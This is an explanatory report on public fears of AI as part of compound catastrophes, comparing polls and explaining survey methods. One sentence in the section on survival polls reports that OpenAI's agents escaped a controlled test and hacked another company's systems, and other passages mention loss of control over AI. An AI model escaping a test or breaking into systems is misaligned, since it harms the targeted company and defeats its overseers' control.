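# Public Fears of AI as Part of a Wider Societal Catastrophe

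## What is a compound catastrophe, and what part could AI play in it?

A compound catastrophe is severe, widespread harm that several crises produce together. A harvest failure during a war is a familiar example. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer factor, which many people fear alongside food shortages, climate disruption and mass unemployment. Some expect these crises to happen together or make one another worse. Researchers who study global risk have related worries, but they use stricter terms and often have different events in mind.

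### Compound catastrophe and polycrisis

According to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, compound events can happen at the same time, in close succession, or concurrently in different regions, and several stresses together can exhaust a society's ability to cope sooner than any of them would alone. In 2020, for example, East Africa faced both desert locusts and Covid-19. The two had unrelated origins, but the pandemic delayed deliveries of pesticide and spraying equipment, and lockdowns disrupted the food trade while the swarms were eating the crops.

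Researchers at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, define the narrower term "global polycrisis" as the "causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems", to a degree that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. These systems include the food supply, international finance and the climate. Because the entanglement must be causal, three disasters in one year are not a polycrisis if none of them affects the others. A polycrisis also doesn't have to reach the scale of a catastrophe, since it could consist of a long decline in the quality of life. The term "compound catastrophe" does imply a great deal of harm, but it leaves open whether the crises merely add up or worsen one another.

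Some critics of the polycrisis idea argue that its users see connections between events that are only weakly related, and that a crisis often prompts cooperation and invention that ease other crises too. The first criticism could also apply to someone with no professional expertise in AI or catastrophic risk who sees a pattern in a bad month of news. In both cases, whether the criticism is fair depends on whether the causal links exist, and establishing that requires evidence about the crises themselves, not only about the people who worry about them.

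### Catastrophic harm and existential harm

Experts have no agreed threshold for "catastrophic". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, a survey repeated over several rounds in which experts see the group's earlier answers and may respond to them. The study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of damage, or an intangible loss on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami killed around 19,000 people and cost about 16.9 trillion yen (roughly 200 billion dollars at the time), so the disaster would meet the financial threshold but fall far short of the one for deaths. Other writers reserve the word for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today. Two experts who both predict a "catastrophe" may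 therefore have in mind death tolls that differ by a factor of several hundred.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The standard formulation, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013), covers both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. The extinction must be premature to count as a catastrophe because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because the universe will run down. The definition also includes lost prospects because humanity could survive and still lose them, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

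A catastrophe differs from an existential catastrophe in whether civilisation can recover. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks into "endurable" ones, which people can recover from or find ways to cope with, and "terminal" ones, which annihilate or irreversibly cripple their targets. Mass unemployment together with famine in a dozen countries would be a catastrophe by almost any definition, but it would be existential only if civilisation never recovered. A combination of crises could make recovery harder because each one uses up the resources needed to recover from the others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls one version of this worry accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up and interact until society can no longer recover, without any single decisive event.

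### AI as cause, aggravator and separate danger

AI could cause one of the crises outright, most obviously job loss. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) sets out the argument that software automates intellectual work, AI-guided robots may later automate physical work, and falling demand for human labour then lowers wages or raises unemployment.

US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. They attributed 28 percent of those cuts to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about a fifth of the total and 160 percent more than a year earlier, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.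 These are announced cuts, some of them for years ahead, and the explanations are the employers' own. A company may well prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because of AI rather than poor sales.

Over the same eleven months, though, total announced job cuts fell by 41 percent, and unemployment was 4.1 percent in October. Employers increasingly cite AI as a reason for cutting jobs, but the United States has nothing like an unemployment crisis.

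AI could instead worsen a crisis it did not cause. ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after global disasters, uses the term "threat multiplier" in *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks* for any stressor that makes other threats worse, such as climate change. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of "planet-centered" AI, divides AI's contributions into material pathways, such as energy use and resource extraction, and informational pathways, such as shaping people's behaviour. A data centre that takes its cooling water from a river in drought contributes through a material pathway, because it leaves less water for everyone else.

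Disinformation during a food shortage is an example of the informational kind. Parts of this scenario already exist. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) examined viral images comparing old and new Walmart receipts, and found that many were AI fabrications that exaggerated two decades of price rises. Vargas (2026), in *AI's latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement*, describes AI-generated and recycled disaster footage from Venezuela and China that spread faster than reliable information. Fear of a shortage can also cause one. Experts in Euronews' *Could doomsday stockpiling fuel a rise in global food waste?* (2026) warn that panic buying could lead to empty shelves and higher prices. Fake images could plausibly lead to a real shortage in this way, but showing that a receipt is fake does not show that it prompted anyone to stock up.

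Finally, AI could be a separate danger that happens to coincide with another crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts AI crises into loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological or cyber attacks. These crises could all start without a drought or a recession, but a government already dealing with one would presumably handle them worse.

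One AI system could play more than one of these parts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) works with a formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

"Threat" means who might do harm and with what capabilities, "vulnerability" means the weaknesses that let the harm through, and "consequence" means the damage that follows. The Federation argues that AI may raise all three at once, because it strengthens attackers, adds complexity to systems that are already opaque, and shortens the time available for a response. Since the factors multiply, a 50% increase in each would more than triple the risk (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4). These numbers are only illustrative, and real values would be very hard to obtain.

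The part people expect AI to play depends a good deal on what they think AI is. The Federation describes three camps. People who see AI as a "mirage" worry about fraud, wasted capital and distracted policymakers. Those who see it as a "normal technology", comparable to steam or electricity, worry about brittle deployment and about dangerous capabilities reaching more people. These worries fit the role of aggravator. The "autonomous power" camp expects systems that may escape human control, so they see AI as a danger in its own right.

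Bales combines several AI harms into a single threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular danger could lead to catastrophe. In this model, the harms interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, and leaves out AI's effects on the climate.

### Three meanings of "combined fear"

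When people fear AI along with other disasters, they may hold any of three quite different beliefs.

People may fear several threats separately, without connecting them. For example, a survey respondent might say, "I worry about AI, and I worry about the price of food."

People may expect the threats to arrive at the same time: "AI and climate change are both going to hit us in the next ten years." This is a claim about timing, and the speaker may have no view on whether one affects the other.

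A respondent may instead believe that one threat worsens another: "AI will take the jobs, and then people won't be able to afford to eat." Only this respondent has described anything like a polycrisis.

Most surveys cover one threat at a time, which makes these beliefs hard to tell apart. Suppose that 60 percent of respondents worry about AI and 60 percent worry about climate change. The share who worry about both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. Even if the pollster published that share, it would not show how many people expect the two disasters to happen together.

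The difference between timing and cause also affects how likely a combination should seem. Suppose someone gives mass unemployment from AI a 20 percent chance and a food crisis the same. If the two are unconnected, the chance of both is 4 percent. If this person thinks mass unemployment would raise the chance of a food crisis to 60 percent, the chance of both is 12 percent. It can't exceed 20 percent, however strong the causal link, because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.

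Real remarks are messier than the invented ones above. In November 2026, a run of technical failures hit Microsoft's email services, banks and American air traffic, and shoppers in several countries began stockpiling. Canned food sales at the British chain Iceland rose by 40 percent at one point, according to Global Times' *多国民众突然忙着囤货* (2026). *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a financial analyst's view that "apocalyptic concerns" on social media helped drive the buying in the United States.

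*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) includes an interview with a content creator who spoke of a "sense of helplessness to see all of it happening concurrently". *Rygter om nært forestående katastrofe går verden rundt* (Juul, 2026), a Danish fact-check, quotes a Norwegian Facebook post that went beyond timing. Its writer noted that dozens of countries were advising households to store food and water, and speculated that a world war, a global power failure and total control of the population might be coming. The post seems to treat these disasters as having a shared hidden source, which the authorities supposedly know about, rather than as causing one another.

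The official explanations were more ordinary. The British and Japanese advice concerned extreme weather, earthquakes and interruptions to public services, and the Trump administration saw "zero" indication of a link between the outages. The Norwegian writer's list doesn't include AI either. Journalists introduced AI as a possible aggravating factor, because companies rush to repair the security flaws that AI tools uncover, and hasty repairs can cause new faults. The episode is decent evidence that some people expect several crises at once, but much weaker evidence that they fear AI as one of them.

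### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the available figures come from closed questions, in which the pollster supplies the possible answers. These questions allow comparison between countries and years, but they can also suggest answers, since a person who had never considered AI a threat can select it after seeing it on the list. A closed question can measure the belief that one threat would worsen another, but only if the pollster asks about it.

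The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so each person has a known chance of selection and the margin of error has a mathematical basis. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for a small payment. Pollsters weight the panel's answers to match the population on traits such as age and education, but weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured.

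In free recall, respondents name threats in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Their answers are better evidence of what is on their minds, and sometimes include a causal story that no pollster would have thought to offer. But someone who leaves AI out may have just thought of war first, so free recall tends to undercount people's fears. Researchers also have to sort the answers into categories, and a reply such as "technology and greed" could fit several.

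Only experiments can show directly that one fear changes another. A researcher randomly assigns people to read about either a threat, such as job losses from AI, or something neutral, and then compares how much the two groups worry about climate change. Random assignment rules out a general tendency to worry as the explanation for any difference between the groups. But these experiments can't establish whether an effect that appears minutes after reading a paragraph would last through a month of ordinary news.

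Expert surveys collect informed judgement on events that have never happened, so the answers cannot be checked against a track record. Like public polls, they can also leave out the combined effect of risks, because a panel that rates two dozen AI risks one by one has not estimated what those risks would do together.

People spell out the causal stories step by step in commentary, which includes essays, speeches and social media posts. Commentary shows what some people believe and how they reason, but not how many others agree. View counts do not measure agreement either. Millions of people saw the November posts about a coming disaster, and the online reaction to the outages included jokes as well as alarm.

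## How does fear of AI rank beside fear of economic collapse, war and climate change?

In the 2026 Chapman University Survey of American Fears, an annual poll that covers dozens of dangers, fear of AI ranked below fear of a world war, roughly level with fear of economic collapse and above fear of climate change. This ranking comes from one country and two questions about AI. An earlier survey in five countries put AI well below climate change, and several of the most widely quoted polls didn't compare it with anything else.

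### Chapman's 2026 list

Chapman University in California surveyed 1,221 American adults online in April 2026 and published the results on 20 October. Respondents answer closed questions, rating each fear separately. Chapman then ranks the fears by the share of people who say they are "afraid" or "very afraid" (Chapman University, *What are Americans really afraid of?*, 2025).

Corrupt government officials ranked first among Americans' fears in 2026, at 61.1 percent, according to カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. American involvement in another world war was second, at 58 percent, and AI harming the political process was third, at 51.9 percent. Next came a loved one's serious illness (51.8 percent), a loved one's death and economic or financial collapse (both 50.6 percent), and AI hurting the economy (49.7 percent). Government tracking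 of personal data, biological warfare and terrorist attacks completed the top ten.

*Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), from the American business radio programme Marketplace, reports that climate change missed the top ten fears in the survey. Fear of AI harming the environment ranked just behind fear of high medical bills, which came 18th. Fears of AI replacing people at work and of AI harming personal relationships were also in the top 25, just behind climate change.

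Only 2.2 percentage points separate third place from seventh. *Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) gives a margin of error of 3.6 points for the 2025 survey of 1,015 people. A similar design with 1,221 people would have a margin of about 3.3 points, so a second sample drawn in the same week could easily have put economic collapse above both AI items. The six-point gap between world war and AI's effect on politics is harder to attribute to chance.

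Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* on the technology site Futurism, reports that Americans fear AI more than the serious illness or death of a loved one. But the political AI item led serious illness by 0.1 points, or about one respondent, and the economic AI item ranked below both illness and death.

Chapman samples more carefully than many pollsters. In 2025 it hired the survey firm SSRS, which recruits its panel mainly by picking postal addresses at random. SSRS invited 1,999 panel members, of whom 1,021 finished the questionnaire, and removed six after checks for careless or insincere answers. The response rate was only 2 percent when people who declined to join the panel are included. SSRS weights the answers to match the population on age, education, party, religion and frequency of internet use. This weighting would not fully correct the results if anxious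 people are more or less willing than others to answer surveys.

### Why AI entered the top ten

Much of the explanation is that Chapman changed its questions. In 2026, the researchers added items that looked at fears of AI separately for the first time, according to Ayhan (2026), in *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish translation of a science news report. The only AI item in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) is about AI replacing people in the workforce, which came 24th with 46.8 percent. The same item is the only one about AI among the 67 fears in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025), where it came 17th with 49.2 percent. Before 2026, the survey therefore had no item for people who feared deepfakes in an election campaign but weren't worried about jobs.

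Fear of AI replacing workers, the only item with an earlier figure for comparison, did not rise in 2026. Its share was 49.2 percent a year earlier. In 2026 it missed the top ten, so its share can't have been above the 47.3 percent recorded for the tenth-ranked fear. A fall of about two points could be chance.

The top ten also became easier to enter. The tenth-ranked fear stood at 52.5 percent in 2024 and 52.7 percent in 2025. Fear of AI harming politics ranked third in 2026 with 51.9 percent, which would have placed it 14th in 2024 and 13th in 2025. It placed that high because most of the fears once above it declined. Fear of economic collapse fell from 58.2 to 50.6 percent, and fear of corrupt officials from 69.1 to 61.1. Of the eight fears in the 2026 top ten that don't involve AI, only fear of world war grew, from 55.3 to 58 percent. Christopher Bader, the sociologist who founded the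 survey, links that increase to the recent conflict with Iran.

The shares of people who reported fearing biological warfare and terrorism fell by 4.1 and 2.6 percentage points, though Bader also speaks of an increase in these fears. They rose in the ranking, from 12th and 15th to ninth and tenth, only because other fears fell further. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, another Chapman sociologist, is more careful in Tangermann's article, warning that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story" and that many fears declined.

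It is unclear why so many fears fell together. Americans may have been calmer in April 2026, but nothing obvious would make people less afraid of both corrupt officials and bereavement in the same year, so the sample or the questionnaire may have changed. Chapman's figures have jumped before. In Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025), most items move by less than five points between the two years, but fear of being unable to pay off college debt rises from 22.2 to 43.1 percent, which seems unlikely to reflect a real change in one year.

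A question with constant wording is a better guide to the trend. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks how many American adults feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023. It has barely changed since, and was 52 percent again in June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 people. Nearly all of the growth came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT was becoming widely known. The question doesn't measure how strong the concern is, so a person who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

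People who use AI tend to fear it less. In Chapman's 2026 survey, 46 percent of people who use AI at least once a week feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never use it. Seth Benzell, who studies the economics of AI, suggests in カラパイア's article that fear may therefore fade as more people use AI. Pew's figures give this little support so far, because concern held steady over three years while AI use spread quickly. The difference in Chapman's survey may also arise because fearful people avoid AI, rather than because using it calms them.

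Chapman's 2024 and 2025 lists of fears have no item on hunger, food shortages or food prices, and none appears in the 2026 top ten. The closest items in 2025 were pollution of drinking water (54.5 percent) and devastating drought (39 percent). Because respondents were asked only about the fears listed, the results can't show whether Americans fear a food crisis more or less than they fear AI.

### Rating threats and choosing between them

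Chapman builds its list of fears by having people rate each threat, which can give opposite results from asking which threat frightens them most. Suppose everyone in a town of 100 people is afraid of AI, 80 are also very afraid of war, and the other 20 are also very afraid of drought. A pollster who asks about each threat separately and counts everyone who is "afraid" or "very afraid" will report 100 percent for AI, 80 percent for war and 20 percent for drought. If the pollster instead asks which threat worries people most, 80 percent will say war, 20 percent will say drought and nobody will say AI.

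Ratings measure how widespread a fear is, while rankings measure its priority relative to other fears. A respondent rates each danger separately, so a nervous person could tick "very afraid" for all 67 on Chapman's 2025 list. In a ranking, AI can rise only if something else falls, even when nobody has become less afraid of anything.

The British research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included the development of AI, which came ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry, according to Zhang and Johnson in *AI becomes a top global concern*, published by the news outlet GZERO Media. Zhang and Johnson also name inflation, war and climate change as global worries, but they do not report that AI had overtaken any of them.

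The figure of a third isn't on the same scale as the half of Americans who told Chapman they were afraid, so it isn't necessarily low. If people chose three concerns from a list of 15, for example, the average concern would get 20 percent, and a third would be high.

The Public First results also give reason not to treat American opinion as typical. The United States and Canada had the highest net share of people expecting AI to make society worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most optimistic, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

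AI also ranked below climate change in a survey for The Elders, a group of former political leaders. *Existential threats* reports answers from 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia in August 2024. Across the five countries, 76 percent called climate change a significant threat, 71 percent said this of pandemics and 60 percent of AI. Chapman's survey also used ratings, but in its 2026 list the highest AI item is at least four points above climate change, whereas here AI is 16 points below.

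The two-year gap between the surveys may account for part of that reversal. Nationality probably matters too, since only 62 percent of the Americans in the survey saw climate change as a significant threat. The wording probably also matters, because people can judge climate change to be a "significant threat" without feeling "afraid" of it.

The Elders also found that 80 percent of respondents feared cyberattacks driven by AI. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have feared this use of AI without calling AI itself a significant threat. Respondents seem to express more concern when a question names a specific harm than when it uses the general label. All of the AI items that Marketplace mentions from Chapman's 2026 survey name a specific harm, so they may have scored higher than a plain item such as "artificial intelligence" would have.

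### Polls on human survival

The most alarming figures of 2026 come from polls that asked about AI alone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that AI could one day put humanity's survival at risk, which makes 73 percent in all. That total could include people who think human extinction is unlikely, since someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred might reasonably be somewhat concerned about it.

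Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a "significant" risk and 26 percent a moderate one, for a total of 63 percent.

Such labels have no agreed numerical meaning. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) cites Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of an existential threat from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. A respondent who agreed with Hubinger could honestly have picked either "moderate" or "significant". Some of the 17 percent surely think AI will end humanity, while others may have used the top of the scale to express strong alarm.

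Quinnipiac also asked Americans to choose which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Some of the 52 percent may also fear autonomous agents, but the result suggests that, when forced to choose, more people see AI as something that makes malicious humans more dangerous than as a danger in its own right.

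These September polls followed weeks of heavy news coverage. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Chapman had collected its answers in April, before these events. Yet broader opinions of AI hardly shifted. In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from Quinnipiac's March poll. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. This was a new high, as Reuters reported, but the rise was equal to the poll's three-point margin of error.

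### How fast people want AI to develop

In March, a slight majority of Americans said in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected. By September, all three polls found that many more people wanted to slow it down than to press ahead, although the size of the majority depended on the answers respondents could choose from.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13 percent said it would be bad, and about a third took neither side. When Politico's respondents chose between two positions, 48 percent said that AI is "good enough" already and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Fifty-eight percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 favored a pause, as did 44 percent of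 Donald Trump's voters.

The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options. Thirty percent of respondents wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Two weeks earlier, Politico's poll had found 48 percent support for a halt. The difference is more likely due to Quinnipiac's milder option than to a fall in support, since many people who prefer a pause to full speed would presumably prefer slower development to either. Politico's question also reminded respondents of what they might lose, which could have made a pause less attractive.

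Safety rules for AI have more public support than any particular pace of development. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 percent opposed it.

One Reuters/Ipsos question set the risks of AI against the worry of losing ground to other countries. Seventy-three percent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent said it was more important to keep its lead. The phrase "safely and responsibly" is hard to oppose, so the real margin may be smaller. Even so, the answers show which concern people put first, unlike a rating of AI alone.

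### Several fears, measured one at a time

These polls measure threats separately. The table gives the main results, with the kind of question that produced each one.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Result for AI | Results for other threats | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, US, April 2026 | Whether they are "afraid" or "very afraid" | Harming politics 51.9%; hurting the economy 49.7% | World war 58%; economic collapse 50.6%; climate change outside the top ten | カラパイア and Marketplace |
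| Chapman, US, 2025 | Same | Replacing workers 49.2% | Economic collapse 58.2%; world war 55.3%; climate change 48.8% | Chapman University |
| Chapman, US, 2024 | Same | Replacing workers 46.8% | World war 55.0%; economic collapse 51.4%; climate change 47.7% | Chapman University |
| Public First, 15 countries | Their top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third | Immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry all lower | Zhang and Johnson |
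| The Elders, 5 countries, August 2024 | Whether each is a significant threat | 60% | Climate change 76%; pandemics 71% | The Elders |
| Quinnipiac, US, September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | No comparison | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Politico, US, 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate | No comparison | The Express Tribune |
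| Reuters/Ipsos, US, September 2026 | AI's present impact on society | 39% negative; 11% positive | No comparison | Reuters |

None of these results shows whether the same people fear AI, war and economic collapse, or whether people expect the three to happen together or one to cause another. Chapman had the same respondents rate both AI and economic collapse, so it could work out how many people fear both, but its published lists give only the total for each fear.

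Chapman's new items do include one causal step. Someone who fears "AI hurting the economy" at least suspects that AI can damage something else, whereas someone who fears a world war need not have any view of what would follow. But "hurting" could mean anything from slower hiring to a financial crash, and respondents could not say whether they expected the damage to spread further.

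## What do people describe when asked how the world might end?

When researchers ask people to name likely causes of human extinction in their own words, most mention war or climate change, and far fewer mention AI. Nine percent of British adults named AI in 2024. In a smaller series of American surveys, the share rose from 7 percent in late 2022 to 34 percent in 2026. Because respondents list the dangers separately, their answers are weak evidence about whether they expect the dangers to combine.

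### What Britons named in 2024

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain for the think tank Rethink Priorities between 31 July and 2 August 2024. It used free recall, giving each person blank spaces to name the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years.

Climate change came first with 58 percent, ahead of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 percent) and pandemics (37 percent). A quarter of respondents named cosmic events such as asteroid strikes, 10 percent named natural disasters and 9 percent named AI. If all answers about war are grouped together, war comes first with 75 percent.

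Famine, drought and shortages of food or water had their own category. Elsey and Moss don't single it out in their discussion, but they rank cosmic events fourth, so presumably fewer than a quarter of respondents gave an answer in this category. The study had no category for unemployment or economic collapse. That makes sense for a question about extinction, since it is hard to see how unemployment could kill everyone. But someone who expected AI to cause unemployment and hunger, and expected humanity to survive both, had no reason to mention either.

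The way answers were sorted may also have hidden some accounts of one crisis causing another. Elsey and Moss had a language model assign each answer to one category and then check its choice, before a person reviewed the results. A reply such as "crops failing because of global warming" could count under climate or food, but not both.

The respondents came from Prolific, an online opt-in panel. Elsey and Moss expected the task to take two minutes and offered 30 pence for it, so the answers are probably first thoughts. Respondents learned the topic only after opening the survey, which should have kept it from attracting people with a special interest in doomsday.

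People can also name a danger without expecting it to happen. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies in the United States and China, found that the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 percent. Yet Elsey and Moss cite an earlier Rethink Priorities survey in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI alone, by 2100, at about 15 percent. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. The surveys had different respondents, so no individual necessarily gave inconsistent answers, but the mismatch suggests that few people have a settled number in mind before they are asked.

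### Newer answers from the United States

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that wants more public awareness of existential risk, has asked Americans a similar question since 2022. In each wave, about 300 adults on Prolific list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most probable. The Observatory counts the answers "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The share naming AI was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025. It reached 34 percent in the latest wave, which followed what the Observatory calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026.

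If these were random samples, the margin of error on the last ten-point rise would be about seven points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. But Prolific's users are volunteers, and people who spend hours on a survey website may well hear more about AI than other Americans do. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34 percent very meaningful in isolation, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. The direction of the trend is more believable than any single figure.

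The Existential Risk Observatory goes too far in calling people who name AI "aware" of the risk and everyone else "unaware". After the December 2025 wave, a reader objected that participants might know the argument about AI but find other dangers more likely. The reply was that people rarely have three other serious extinction worries. The British results make that doubtful, since about nine in ten respondents filled all three spaces, most of them without naming AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, in which 73 percent of Americans expressed concern that AI could threaten human survival, also suggests that many of the "unaware" would express worry if asked directly.

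Direct questions about AI ending humanity show growing concern in the United States as well, though only in part of the population. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent.

Britain has no free-recall series as recent as the American one. The British figure of 9 percent, from 2024, is probably out of date, because YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising concern. The American figure of 34 percent isn't a safe substitute, because the American share was already higher in the spring of 2024, at 15 percent, a few months before the British survey.

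### Why a list changes the answers

People cite AI more often when they choose from a list than when they answer unprompted. YouGov (2023) asked Britons to select up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 17 percent selected robots or artificial intelligence, up from 5 percent in 2016 and 7 percent in 2022. The 2023 figure is nearly double the 9 percent who named AI unprompted a year later. Climate change was selected less often from YouGov's list (38 percent) than it was named unprompted (58 percent).

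Much of the gap between the two polls' percentages comes from the number of answers people gave. Most of Elsey and Moss's respondents wrote down three threats, whereas YouGov's respondents selected about two on average, which lowers every percentage in the YouGov poll. Multiplying YouGov's figures by 1.5 roughly corrects for this.

| Threat | YouGov's list, 2023 | The same, scaled to three answers | Free recall, 2024 |
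|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 83% | 42% (75% with all other war) |
| Climate change | 38% | 57% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 44% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 26% | 9% |

The correction is crude, because nobody can select the same threat twice, so a third answer would have gone disproportionately to less popular threats. Even so, it eliminates the difference for climate change. It also brings nuclear war close to the free-recall total for all kinds of war, which is the fairer comparison if people who would have written "war" select "nuclear war" from a list. For AI, the correction widens the gap. With equal numbers of answers, people might choose AI from a list nearly three times as often as they think of it themselves.

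Elsey and Moss suggest two possible reasons. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list and find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, then feel able to choose it once they see it on a list.

The first reason seems more likely. The respondents typed their answers into an online form, where they had little to gain by appearing sensible. In a separate question, YouGov found that only 17 percent of Britons first thought of AI's apocalyptic potential when the topic came up, while 52 percent thought of everyday matters such as jobs. People also seem more likely to choose other threats when reminded of them. The extinction of bees tied with AI at 17 percent in the 2023 poll, and it seems unlikely that one Briton in six would have named bees unprompted. The timing of YouGov's poll may also have contributed, since it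 came just after leading AI researchers had made headlines by comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

Even when a poll lists AI as an option, few Americans choose it if they can pick only one. Ipsos' *An economic meltdown is the doomsday Americans fear the most. Here's why* reports a poll from Joe Biden's presidency in which Americans chose the scenario they feared most from a list of five. A third chose total economic collapse, 25 percent World War III, 19 percent climate change, 12 percent another pandemic and 2 percent "killer robots". When Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans for the single most likely cause of extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI. Neither result shows how many people would have put AI second or third.

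Ipsos's phrase "killer robots" reduced AI's share further because it sounds like a film and leaves out most of what people fear from AI. An American who expected AI to destroy so many jobs that the economy collapsed would reasonably have chosen economic collapse. Some of the 33 percent may therefore have had AI in mind, but we can't tell how many from a list of mutually exclusive disasters.

### Which threats people name together

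Most of Elsey and Moss's respondents named three threats, so the data could in principle show whether people who mention AI also tend to mention food shortages or climate change. Elsey and Moss looked for such pairs, but the limit of three answers hindered their analysis.

If people choose three out of ten threats at random, each threat appears on 30 percent of the lists. But among people who named AI, only two spaces remain for the other nine threats, so climate change appears on just 22 percent of their lists. AI and climate change therefore look negatively related, even though everyone chose at random.

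This holds more generally. If everyone gives exactly three answers, each counted as 1 if the person named the threat and 0 if not, the total is the same for every respondent and can't vary with anything. The covariances between AI and all the other threats must therefore add up to a fixed negative number:

sum of covariances with AI = −p(1 − p)

where p is the share of people who name AI. With p at 9 percent, the sum is about −0.08. One or two threats could still go together with AI, but only if others were even more negatively related to it.

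Elsey and Moss tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they took the 1,302 people who had given exactly three answers and measured each answer relative to the rest of that person's answers, which reduces the built-in negative relationship. Second, they shuffled the answers 1,000 times while preserving how often each threat appeared and how many answers each person gave. A pair that occurred much more often in the real data than in the shuffled data would be a sign of a real connection.

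The strongest relationships in both analyses were negative. People who wrote "nuclear war" seldom also wrote "war", and people who wrote "climate change" seldom also wrote "pollution", presumably because they felt they had already covered the subject. There was also tentative evidence that people who named nuclear weapons were more likely to name cosmic events, and that those who named pandemics were less likely to name overpopulation. Elsey and Moss warn against reading much into these relationships, and they found no robust cluster around AI.

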